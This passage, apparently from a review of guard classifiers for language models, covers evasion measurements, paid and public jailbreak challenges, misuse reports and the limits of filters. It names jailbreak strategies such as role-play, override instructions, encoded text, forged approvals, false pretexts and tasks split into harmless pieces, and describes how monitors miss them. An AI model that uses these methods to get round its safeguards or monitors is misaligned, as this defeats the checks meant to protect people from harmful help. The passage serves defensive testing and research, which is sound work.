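On a social network, evaders must keep a post readable to people. But a language model can interpret text that few people could, including text that a smaller classifier misses. This gap is hard to avoid, because a classifier as capable as the guarded model would take about as much compute to run. A probe may narrow the gap, since it uses the guarded model's own interpretation of the text.

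A model's own refusals can have a similar gap. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash's rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0% after it learned an artificial way of writing, though it still did ordinary tasks well in it. The experiment did not test a guard classifier.

The two kinds of service also measure failure differently. A platform wants few people to encounter banned content, so it can tolerate a small evasion rate, and missing one banned upload in 198,000 would be a very good result. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final version of Anthropic's system is more worrying, because whoever finds such a method can reuse it or publish it.

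A single harmful answer may still be of limited use. Sharma and colleagues note that someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed help at nearly every step of making a weapon. Their best attacker got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. At that rate, if the steps were independent, the chance of getting full detail at every step of a ten-step process would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The researchers offer this kind of calculation only as an illustration. Similar steps would tend to succeed together, and an expert could fill in what the model left out.

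One reported bypass can have large consequences even without known harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened after the company released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code to exploit one. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

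Anthropic says that much weaker models could produce the same results, and that the bypass reached only a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure doesn't show how well the classifier would block other techniques.

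Language model providers also lack reports from other people. Employees reported the phishing emails that had passed their companies' filters, but in a private chat, usually only the person who asked for a harmful answer sees it. The provider therefore has to review conversations to find what its classifier missed.

The provider receives every prompt and can examine a user's whole history. It can notice someone who keeps triggering the classifiers, ban the account, and retrain the classifier on the failed attempts. This makes a long search for a prompt that evades the classifier risky, as it is on a platform. The provider loses this advantage if an evader can practise somewhere else. Some guard classifiers are free to download, and others are sold as separate services.

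### Fixed alterations and automated search

In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues compared eight guard classifiers of three types. TypeSafe AI's Jev returns probabilities for questions that a developer sets in advance. Five general language models, two from OpenAI's GPT family and three from the Chinese GLM family, acted as judges by following written instructions. The other two systems, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, are purpose-built classifiers.

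The researchers gave the systems the same altered versions of 100 harmful requests, which tested input moderation, and 100 phishing emails. They counted an evasion only if the system had flagged the unaltered item. They also ran an automated search that tried combinations of phrases from a pool of nine, with at most eight queries per item.

| Task and alteration | Evasion rate, Jev | Evasion rate, language-model judges |
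|---|---|---|
| Requests: commands or excuses aimed at the judge | 0–1% | 0–6% |
| Requests: translation into Chinese | 8–14% | 8–14% |
| Requests: harmless padding | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Requests: forged approvals | 0% | up to 9% |
| Requests: asking for a less harmful kind of answer | 9% | 15–56% |
| Requests: automated search | 10% (5 of 50) | 22% (11 of 50, GPT-6 Astra only) |
| Phishing: false statement of purpose | 0% | 0–28% |
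| Phishing: two forged approvals combined | 29% | 8–33% |
| Phishing: automated search | 12–14% (6–7 of 50) | 26–40% (13–20 of 50, GPT-6 Astra only) |

Most of the fixed alterations to requests had little effect. The judges changed their decisions on 5% to 9% of requests when the researchers resubmitted them unaltered, so evasion rates of a few percent may be noise. Jev changed only 1% of its decisions. Evaders also have a reason to resend the same request if a judge is inconsistent.

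The highest rate for requests, 56% against GPT-6 Astra, may not reflect a failure. In that test, the message still contained the harmful request but asked only for a general explanation that would do little harm, so a judge may have been right to let it through. The researchers would have had to check a model's replies to find out, and they didn't.

Jev was hard to fool partly because it was strict. It flagged 27% of harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones, compared with 9% to 17% for the language-model judges. The rates on ordinary traffic would probably be lower. The explanation-only alteration got seven requests past Jev, but Jev's confidence was low on all seven, so a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person would have caught them.

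Robustness also depended on the task. Forged approvals got no harmful requests past Jev, but they did get up to 29% of the phishing emails it had flagged past it. Jev caught only 62% of unaltered phishing emails, while the GLM judges caught 77% to 81%. The largest effect in the study was on Llama Guard 3, which let through 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged when a false statement about the email's purpose was added. But a similar statement made Prompt Guard 2 flag more of the hidden instructions it was meant to detect.

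The search in the table was too limited to show how much search can add. It had only nine phrases and eight queries to work with, whereas Le and colleagues' far more successful search against Perspective had thousands of spellings to choose from. The search did worse against GPT-6 Astra than the best fixed alteration, even though the researchers ran it only on the 50 blocked requests nearest the threshold, which should have been the easiest to get through, and applied the fixed alterations to every flagged request.

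Hiding the score from the search made no clear difference. When the search received only the decision, it succeeded on 4 of 50 requests against Jev and 14 of 50 against GPT-6 Astra. The whole search against Jev cost about five cents.

Li, Huang and colleagues also summarize an earlier test by Wu and Lim, who attacked Jev with hidden instructions built from 510 existing cases. Fixed attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time, and an automated optimizer raised this only to 3.5%. But automated adaptive attacks have broken other published defences that had resisted fixed attacks.

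In the comparison's first run, the model that translated the requests into Chinese silently refused 43% of them. Translation then appeared to work on 23% to 38% of requests against the other judges but only 8% against Jev. The gap disappeared once the researchers translated every request.

### People who were paid to break the classifiers

Unlike a search with nine phrases, people can change their whole approach after a failure. To test the 2025 classifiers, Sharma and colleagues recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. They invited 405 of about 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 were active over two months. To earn the full reward of up to $15,000, attackers had to find one method that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions.

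They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, but none answered all ten at that level. Many of the best reports scored well because of weaknesses in the grading system rather than failures of the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others obtained very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

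The classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes this result less impressive. Like the phishing detector PhishZoo, they were hard to evade partly because they blocked so much. These attackers never tested the later version, which used less compute and added few extra refusals.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a public challenge in February 2025 that had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another borderline.

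The most successful strategies included role-play, instructions meant to override the system's own, encoded text, and harmless words substituted for sensitive ones. The last two resemble the respellings and code words used on social media. The summary doesn't give a success rate for each strategy, so it's unclear which worked best.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after the first success.

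Fable 5's safeguards went through similar tests in 2026. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that about 100,000 attempts in a public programme, over an estimated 1,000 hours, produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. Soon after the launch, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

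The number of successful attacks therefore depends on who decides what qualifies as one. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale based on how much a method adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to obtain and use. An agreed scale would make such disputes easier to settle, especially if someone other than the developer applied it.

### How real users got past safeguards

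Invited attackers show what is possible, but not what people with harmful aims usually do. The main evidence of usual behavior comes from misuse reports, for which companies choose the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. It omits routine attempts that the classifiers blocked, as well as anyone who escaped detection.

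One well-known spying campaign involved no altered text. Anthropic detected it in September 2025 and linked the group behind it to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* says the group targeted about 30 organizations and succeeded against a handful. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the attackers told Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm and split the operation into tasks that looked innocent on their own.

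Normalization can't help against false pretexts and split-up tasks, because they change a request's apparent purpose and can leave its wording ordinary. As Anthropic says of its cybersecurity classifiers, hackers and security staff may both need to test whether a system is vulnerable, and the difference is who is asking and whether they have permission. For Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block such high-risk requests from everyone until it can better identify legitimate users.

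A classifier that scores one exchange at a time can miss a harmful task that a user has split across several exchanges. Each exchange may be acceptable on its own, and the harmful purpose may appear only when someone examines the account's activity as a whole.

Participants in the public challenge also had more reason than the spies to disguise their wording, because no cover story makes detailed instructions for a chemical weapon acceptable. The spies needed help with work that security professionals do every day, so a false identity could be enough. One spying campaign can't establish how common each method is, but it suggests that tests using only altered text would miss an important way to evade a guard classifier.

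Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample probably over-represents people who used Claude heavily. About 84% had sought help with defence evasion, which means hiding malicious software or activity from security tools. That figure doesn't measure how many disguised their requests to get past Claude's classifiers.

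Banning accounts works less well when attackers use someone else's. In one case in the September 2026 report, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A ban would have fallen on the victim's account, as with the hijacked Weibo accounts that posted altered adverts.

The same report describes something close to an optimized attack in the field. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malicious software. If a product detected it, the agents changed and rebuilt the software until it passed. This automated search was guided by a detector's decisions, but it targeted malware detectors rather than guard classifiers, and the report doesn't specify whether the agents used scores or gradients. Still, the case shows that AI agents have already taken over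 some of the engineering work that used to make such attacks expensive.

The report found no misuse of Fable 5 or Anthropic's other most capable models, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. Those models' stronger safeguards may partly explain this. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months covered, and attackers could use Anthropic's less heavily guarded models instead.

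## Testing and building guard classifiers

A classifier updated to block one reported technique, as Anthropic's was for Fable 5, may still miss others. A useful test therefore covers the alterations people already use, simple alterations that are new to the classifier, and attacks by people who study the classifier and adapt to it.

### A test in three parts

| Part | Source of the items | What the result shows | What it cannot show |
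|---|---|---|---|
| Collected alterations | Real traffic, with new items added regularly | How well the classifier handles known evasion | Evasion that nobody has noticed |
| Unseen combinations | Simple alterations combined in ways absent from the training data | Whether the classifier learned more than its examples | How often people use these combinations |
| Adaptive attacks | People or programs that change their approach after each refusal | How much effort it took to find a way through | How often ordinary evaders succeed |

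Developers can roughly forecast a classifier's performance in use by testing it on collected alterations and weighting each one by how often people use it. The collection needs items from audits and outside reports as well as from the classifier's own flags, because the classifier would catch every item it had already flagged. To check whether a classifier keeps up as people change their methods, developers can train it on items from before a certain date and test it on later ones.

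*PL-Guard* (2025) offers a simple way to test unseen combinations. Its developers made between 1 and 20 random changes, such as typing errors, scanning errors and swapped letters, to each of 900 Polish test items. Such a test works only if the items stay out of the training data. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose training data turned out to contain 765 of the 900 altered items. The classifier appeared to lose no accuracy on altered text because it had memorized the test.

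Random changes can also garble a request so badly that the guarded model can't follow it, and a classifier that misses such a request does no harm. Developers should count only altered requests that still get a harmful answer when the classifier is off.

Adaptive attacks test a classifier's worst-case performance. A failed attack shows only that the attackers' effort was not enough, so reports should include the hours, queries and access they had. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers needed an average of 27 hours to find each of the four methods that got answers to every question under the older Claude safeguards. The only such method found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. That is encouraging, but one case is weak evidence of how long the next attacker would need.

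All three parts also need harmless items, some of which should carry the same alterations. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text, which face many of the same edits as guard classifiers. They set each detector to flag 1% of ordinary human writing, but one flagged 98% of the human writing after they added invisible characters. The chance that this detector scored a random AI text above a random human one was 75% with no alterations, nearly 100% when only the AI text was altered, and 58% when both were. Altering only the AI text would therefore have made the detector seem to improve.

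Measuring false positives takes many more items than measuring misses. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful items, a test on 1,000 of them estimates that rate with a margin of error of about two percentage points. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, a test on 1,000 of them would produce one false flag on average, too few to compare two classifiers.

### What a single score hides

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares three of them: the probe the researchers chose for further experiments; a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs; and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, following written instructions.

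| Test set | Chosen probe | AlphaEvolve's early probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmful requests missed | 8.6% | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long texts missed | 3.0% | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 26.3% | 33.2% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| Requests reworded by a model missed | 42.5% | 28.1% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
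| Combined error | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |

The two probes have almost the same combined error, but one misses 2.4% of known jailbreaks and the other misses 42.3%. The first probe misses more reworded requests than the second. The combined error is low partly because it weights a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but a developer who saw only the last row would not know that the chosen probe misses two in five reworded requests.

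Kramár and colleagues call the reworded set adaptive, but a model rewrote each request only once, without feedback from the classifier, so the set belongs with the unseen alterations. An earlier version that revised its requests after feedback was not significantly more successful, though a more skilled attacker might be.

A test set without harmless items can mislead because it doesn't measure false positives. One Polish benchmark consists of 520 harmful prompts, 505 of them about crime. *Baszta* reports that a classifier tuned on part of this benchmark scored well on the rest but flagged every safe text as crime. Tuning the same classifier on a balanced set cut the share of safe texts it flagged to 5.5%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.70 to 0.50 on the harmful prompts.

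### Normalization and training

Normalization takes almost no compute, and it works very well on the changes it was designed to reverse. Shill and Nandi used it to exactly restore 97% of the texts that contained invisible characters, and all nine detectors returned to their usual performance. But replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut one detector's catch rate from 74% to 30%, and normalization recovered none of the loss because the synonyms were already in standard form.

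Normalizing more letters doesn't always work better. Normalizing text with a table of 47 look-alike letters restored most of the lost detection without adding false flags. Unicode's much longer official list replaced more of the altered letters but didn't restore detection, and it increased false flags on ordinary human writing for four of the nine detectors.

Normalization is less effective against combined alterations. On the Polish crime benchmark, six kinds of alteration lowered *Baszta*'s average F1 from 0.496 to 0.405, and normalization recovered about three-quarters of the loss, raising it to 0.473. For the heaviest combination, which lowered F1 to 0.343, normalization recovered only about half the loss, raising it to 0.426. The researchers wrote the normalizer to reverse changes they could generate themselves, so real evaders would probably do better. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports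 that one way of preprocessing the input even raised the success rate of attacks based on noise and filler, from 20.7% to 26.2% in one set of tests.

Developers can also train a classifier on altered examples, but normalizing those examples first removes the alterations it is meant to learn from. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained detectors of AI-written text with and without normalization at each stage. The table gives the share of AI-written text that each detector caught when set to flag 1% of human writing.

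| Training text | Incoming text left as it was | Incoming text normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized | 79.5% | 94.5% |
| Left as it was | 93.8% | 96.6% |

Normalizing the training text turned 35.4% of the examples in one large collection into exact copies of others. The researchers' software removed these as duplicates, so the detector was never trained on some of the alterations it would have to handle. Training on the altered text and normalizing only incoming text gave the best result. The gain over the worst arrangement came almost entirely from two of the twelve kinds of alteration, look-alike letters and invisible characters, so it provides little evidence about rewording.

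Sharma and colleagues found that adding synthetic examples of harmless topics to the training data improved their classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifiers could better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In early experiments, adding topics that a previous version had refused too often also reduced false positives. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) proposes training guard classifiers to give consistent scores when an answer is reworded, a change that normalization can't reverse.

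### Answers, conversations and accounts

Giving a classifier more context can also make it harder to evade. Anthropic's exchange classifier scores each answer together with its prompt, which may have helped but used about 50% more computation.

Some harmful requests become recognizable only over several messages. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that the share of safe responses from three open models was high on the first message but fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. Conversations are also difficult for classifiers. The chosen Gemini probe missed three times as many harmful conversations as short harmful requests, and it flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

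Specialized classifiers may do better. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, by Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler (2026), describes one that summarizes each message, then analyzes how the messages relate. On 14,038 conversations, it had an F1 score of 0.94, 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, the best alternative tested, and half the false positive rate.

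Tests of multi-turn guard classifiers can easily reward superficial cues. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) points out that in one existing dataset for telling gradual attacks from direct ones, every gradual attack has three user messages and every direct attack has one, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score. On the paper's own synthetic conversations, which all have the same length, three existing systems ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones almost perfectly. On conversations written by people, a small version of Llama Guard 3 did so only 69.5% of the time, while Qwen3Guard still did so 99.7% of the time. The test on human-written conversations is also flawed, because the harmful and harmless ones came from different datasets and a classifier might partly be recognizing the source.

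Reviewing a whole account can reveal a task that a user has split across conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compared checking a user's latest requests with keeping a store of that user's most suspicious ones. The store worked better when a user hid harmful requests among many harmless ones, but an attack adapted to it still raised the false positive rate considerably. Using account history also requires the provider to retain data about every user, and *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that it loses much of its value if the provider can't tell that several accounts belong together.

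### Retraining after a new evasion

A provider can respond quickly to each new attack instead of trying to resist every attack in advance. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six known types of jailbreak. They took one successful example of each, had a language model write 1,000 variations, and retrained an input classifier on them. The success rate fell by 99.6% for the same types of attack and by 93.6% for modified versions. An attack that had worked half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time, or 3.2% after modification. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

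Text-matching rules written from the same examples also worked well on the original attacks but did much worse on the modified ones. Generating more variations helped a lot, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

The models in this experiment are now old, and the attackers couldn't respond to the retrained classifier. The experiment also started with an example of a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider could recognize harmful answers afterwards, but finding the first one may take longer than retraining.

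### Ninety true flags among ten thousand false ones

Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

$$100 \times 0.90 = 90 \text{ true flags}, \qquad 9{,}999{,}900 \times 0.001 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ false flags}$$

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, even though the classifier labels about 99.9% of all requests correctly. If reviewers spend two minutes on each flag, checking them all takes about 336 hours a day. If the classifier flagged only 0.05% of traffic, as Anthropic's final system did, there would still be about 5,000 flags a day.

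The same effect appears in real traffic, at less extreme rates. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compares safety classifiers on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users, judging each classifier's flags by that classifier's own rules. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Classifier | Prompts flagged | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard | 85 | 66 | 19 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 |
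| Qwen3Guard | 581 | 66 | 515 |

All three classifiers found about the same number of harmful prompts, but Qwen3Guard raised 27 times as many false alarms as Bielik Guard. *Baszta* reports that Qwen3Guard caught 98.5% of the 520 harmful Polish prompts, where false alarms are impossible, and Bielik Guard caught 67.5%. A developer would choose a different classifier depending on which test they saw.

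Now suppose everyone with a harmful request starts using a simple alteration that halves the catch rate. The classifier catches 45 requests instead of 90, and misses 55 instead of 10. The total number of flags falls from about 10,090 to 10,045. The number of false flags varies by about 100 from day to day by chance, so a drop of 45 in the total would go unnoticed. Reviewers who checked every flag would notice fewer true ones, but they couldn't tell whether the classifier had got worse or people had sent fewer harmful requests.

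Combining flags by account makes the problem easier. Suppose each user sends 20 requests a day, so the 100 harmful requests come from five users. If the service investigates anyone with at least three flags, it will almost certainly find all five, even at the reduced catch rate of 45%. If false flags were independent, fewer than one of the roughly 500,000 harmless users would reach three. In practice, a chemist or a security tester will trigger the classifier repeatedly, so many more harmless users would reach three. An evader who spreads requests over many accounts would escape the rule.

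### How large an audit has to be

The Polish comparison doesn't show how many harmful prompts each system missed, because the annotators checked only the flagged prompts. A random audit of passed requests can provide an estimate, but it has to be very large when harmful requests are rare.

In the example of 10 million requests a day, about one in a million requests that the classifier passes is harmful before the alteration spreads, and about 5.5 in a million are afterwards. By the rule of three, a random audit would then need about 545,000 passed requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful request. But finding one wouldn't show that anything had changed, since the classifier was already missing some.

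An audit of 1.3 million passed requests would contain an average of 1.3 harmful ones before the change and 7.2 after it. If the service raises an alarm at four or more harmful requests, it will have about a 93% chance of detecting the change and a 4% chance of a false alarm. People would need about 10,800 hours to label the requests at 30 seconds each. A language model could do it faster, but if it wrongly labelled 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful, it would produce 1,300 false findings to check alongside the seven real ones.

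A service can audit fewer requests by sampling only the most suspicious ones. Suppose a second classifier ranks the passed traffic, and its 10,000 most suspicious requests include 60% of the harmful ones. That group would hold six harmful requests before the change and 33 after. Auditing a random sample of about 2,200 requests from the group would then reveal the change as reliably as auditing 1.3 million from all passed traffic.

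The smaller audit works only if the alteration doesn't also fool the second classifier. If it does, the missed requests drop out of the suspicious group and the audit finds fewer of them than before. The service therefore still needs to randomly sample the requests outside that group, even though a small sample can detect only a large failure there.

The service can test the live classifier every day on 200 harmful requests with alterations from the collected test set, without waiting for an audit. A fall from 180 caught to 90 would be obvious immediately. The audit is needed for alterations that nobody has collected yet, but it is much less sensitive when only some evaders use them. If a tenth of the harmful requests carried the alteration, daily misses would rise only from 10 to 14.5, and an audit of 1.3 million would usually not detect the increase.

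### What filters can't guarantee

Two theoretical papers argue that no amount of testing and retraining could produce a perfect filter. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) considered a filter that reads only a model's output and judges its meaning. Suppose the model can give four answers, A, B, C and D, and the filter bans C and D. If the user and the model have agreed to swap A and C, the model can send A and the user will understand it as C. A filter that can't rule out this agreement has to ban A as well.

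In general, let $y$ be a banned answer and $g$ a reversible encoding that the model can apply and the user can undo:

$$x = g(y), \qquad y = g^{-1}(x)$$

For any allowed text $x$ and any banned text $y$, some encoding turns $y$ into $x$. If the user might know any encoding at all, every allowed text could carry a banned meaning, so the filter must ban everything or nothing.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any encoding accurately, that the user can reverse it, and that the filter doesn't know which one they are using. Real models make mistakes when they disguise their answers, as Claude Opus 4's loss of accuracy showed. An exchange classifier also receives the prompt, which often explains the encoding. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover filters that use both the input and the output, or methods that read a model's internal activations. They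 argue that such filters would still struggle to detect harmful tasks split into harmless pieces, although the user then has to know how the pieces fit together.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use time-lock puzzles to prove a limit on filters that check the prompt. A time-lock puzzle is a cryptographic way to hide a message. The puzzle is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. If a prompt hides a harmful instruction this way, a large model may have time to uncover it, while a filter that runs much faster can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

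This result applies to filters that are significantly faster than the model, as nearly all guard classifiers are to keep costs down. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide among. Most importantly, it shows only that some model exists for which filtering fails. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later.

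They also prove that output filters can fail, even ones with more computing power than the model, but the proof applies only where it is very hard to judge whether an answer is harmful. An example might be a business plan whose damage becomes clear only when someone carries it out. Step-by-step instructions for a known weapon are easier to judge. Both results concern filters outside the model, so they leave open whether a probe that reads the model's activations would succeed.

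An imperfect filter may still be worth having. Glukhov and colleagues accept that better detection makes evasion harder, and recommend treating evasion as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. In the earlier cost example, cutting the success rate of a simple edit from 20% to 2% would raise the cost per success from 2.05 to 25. But attackers can reuse a jailbreak, so the protection also depends on how soon the provider discovers it and retrains the classifier.
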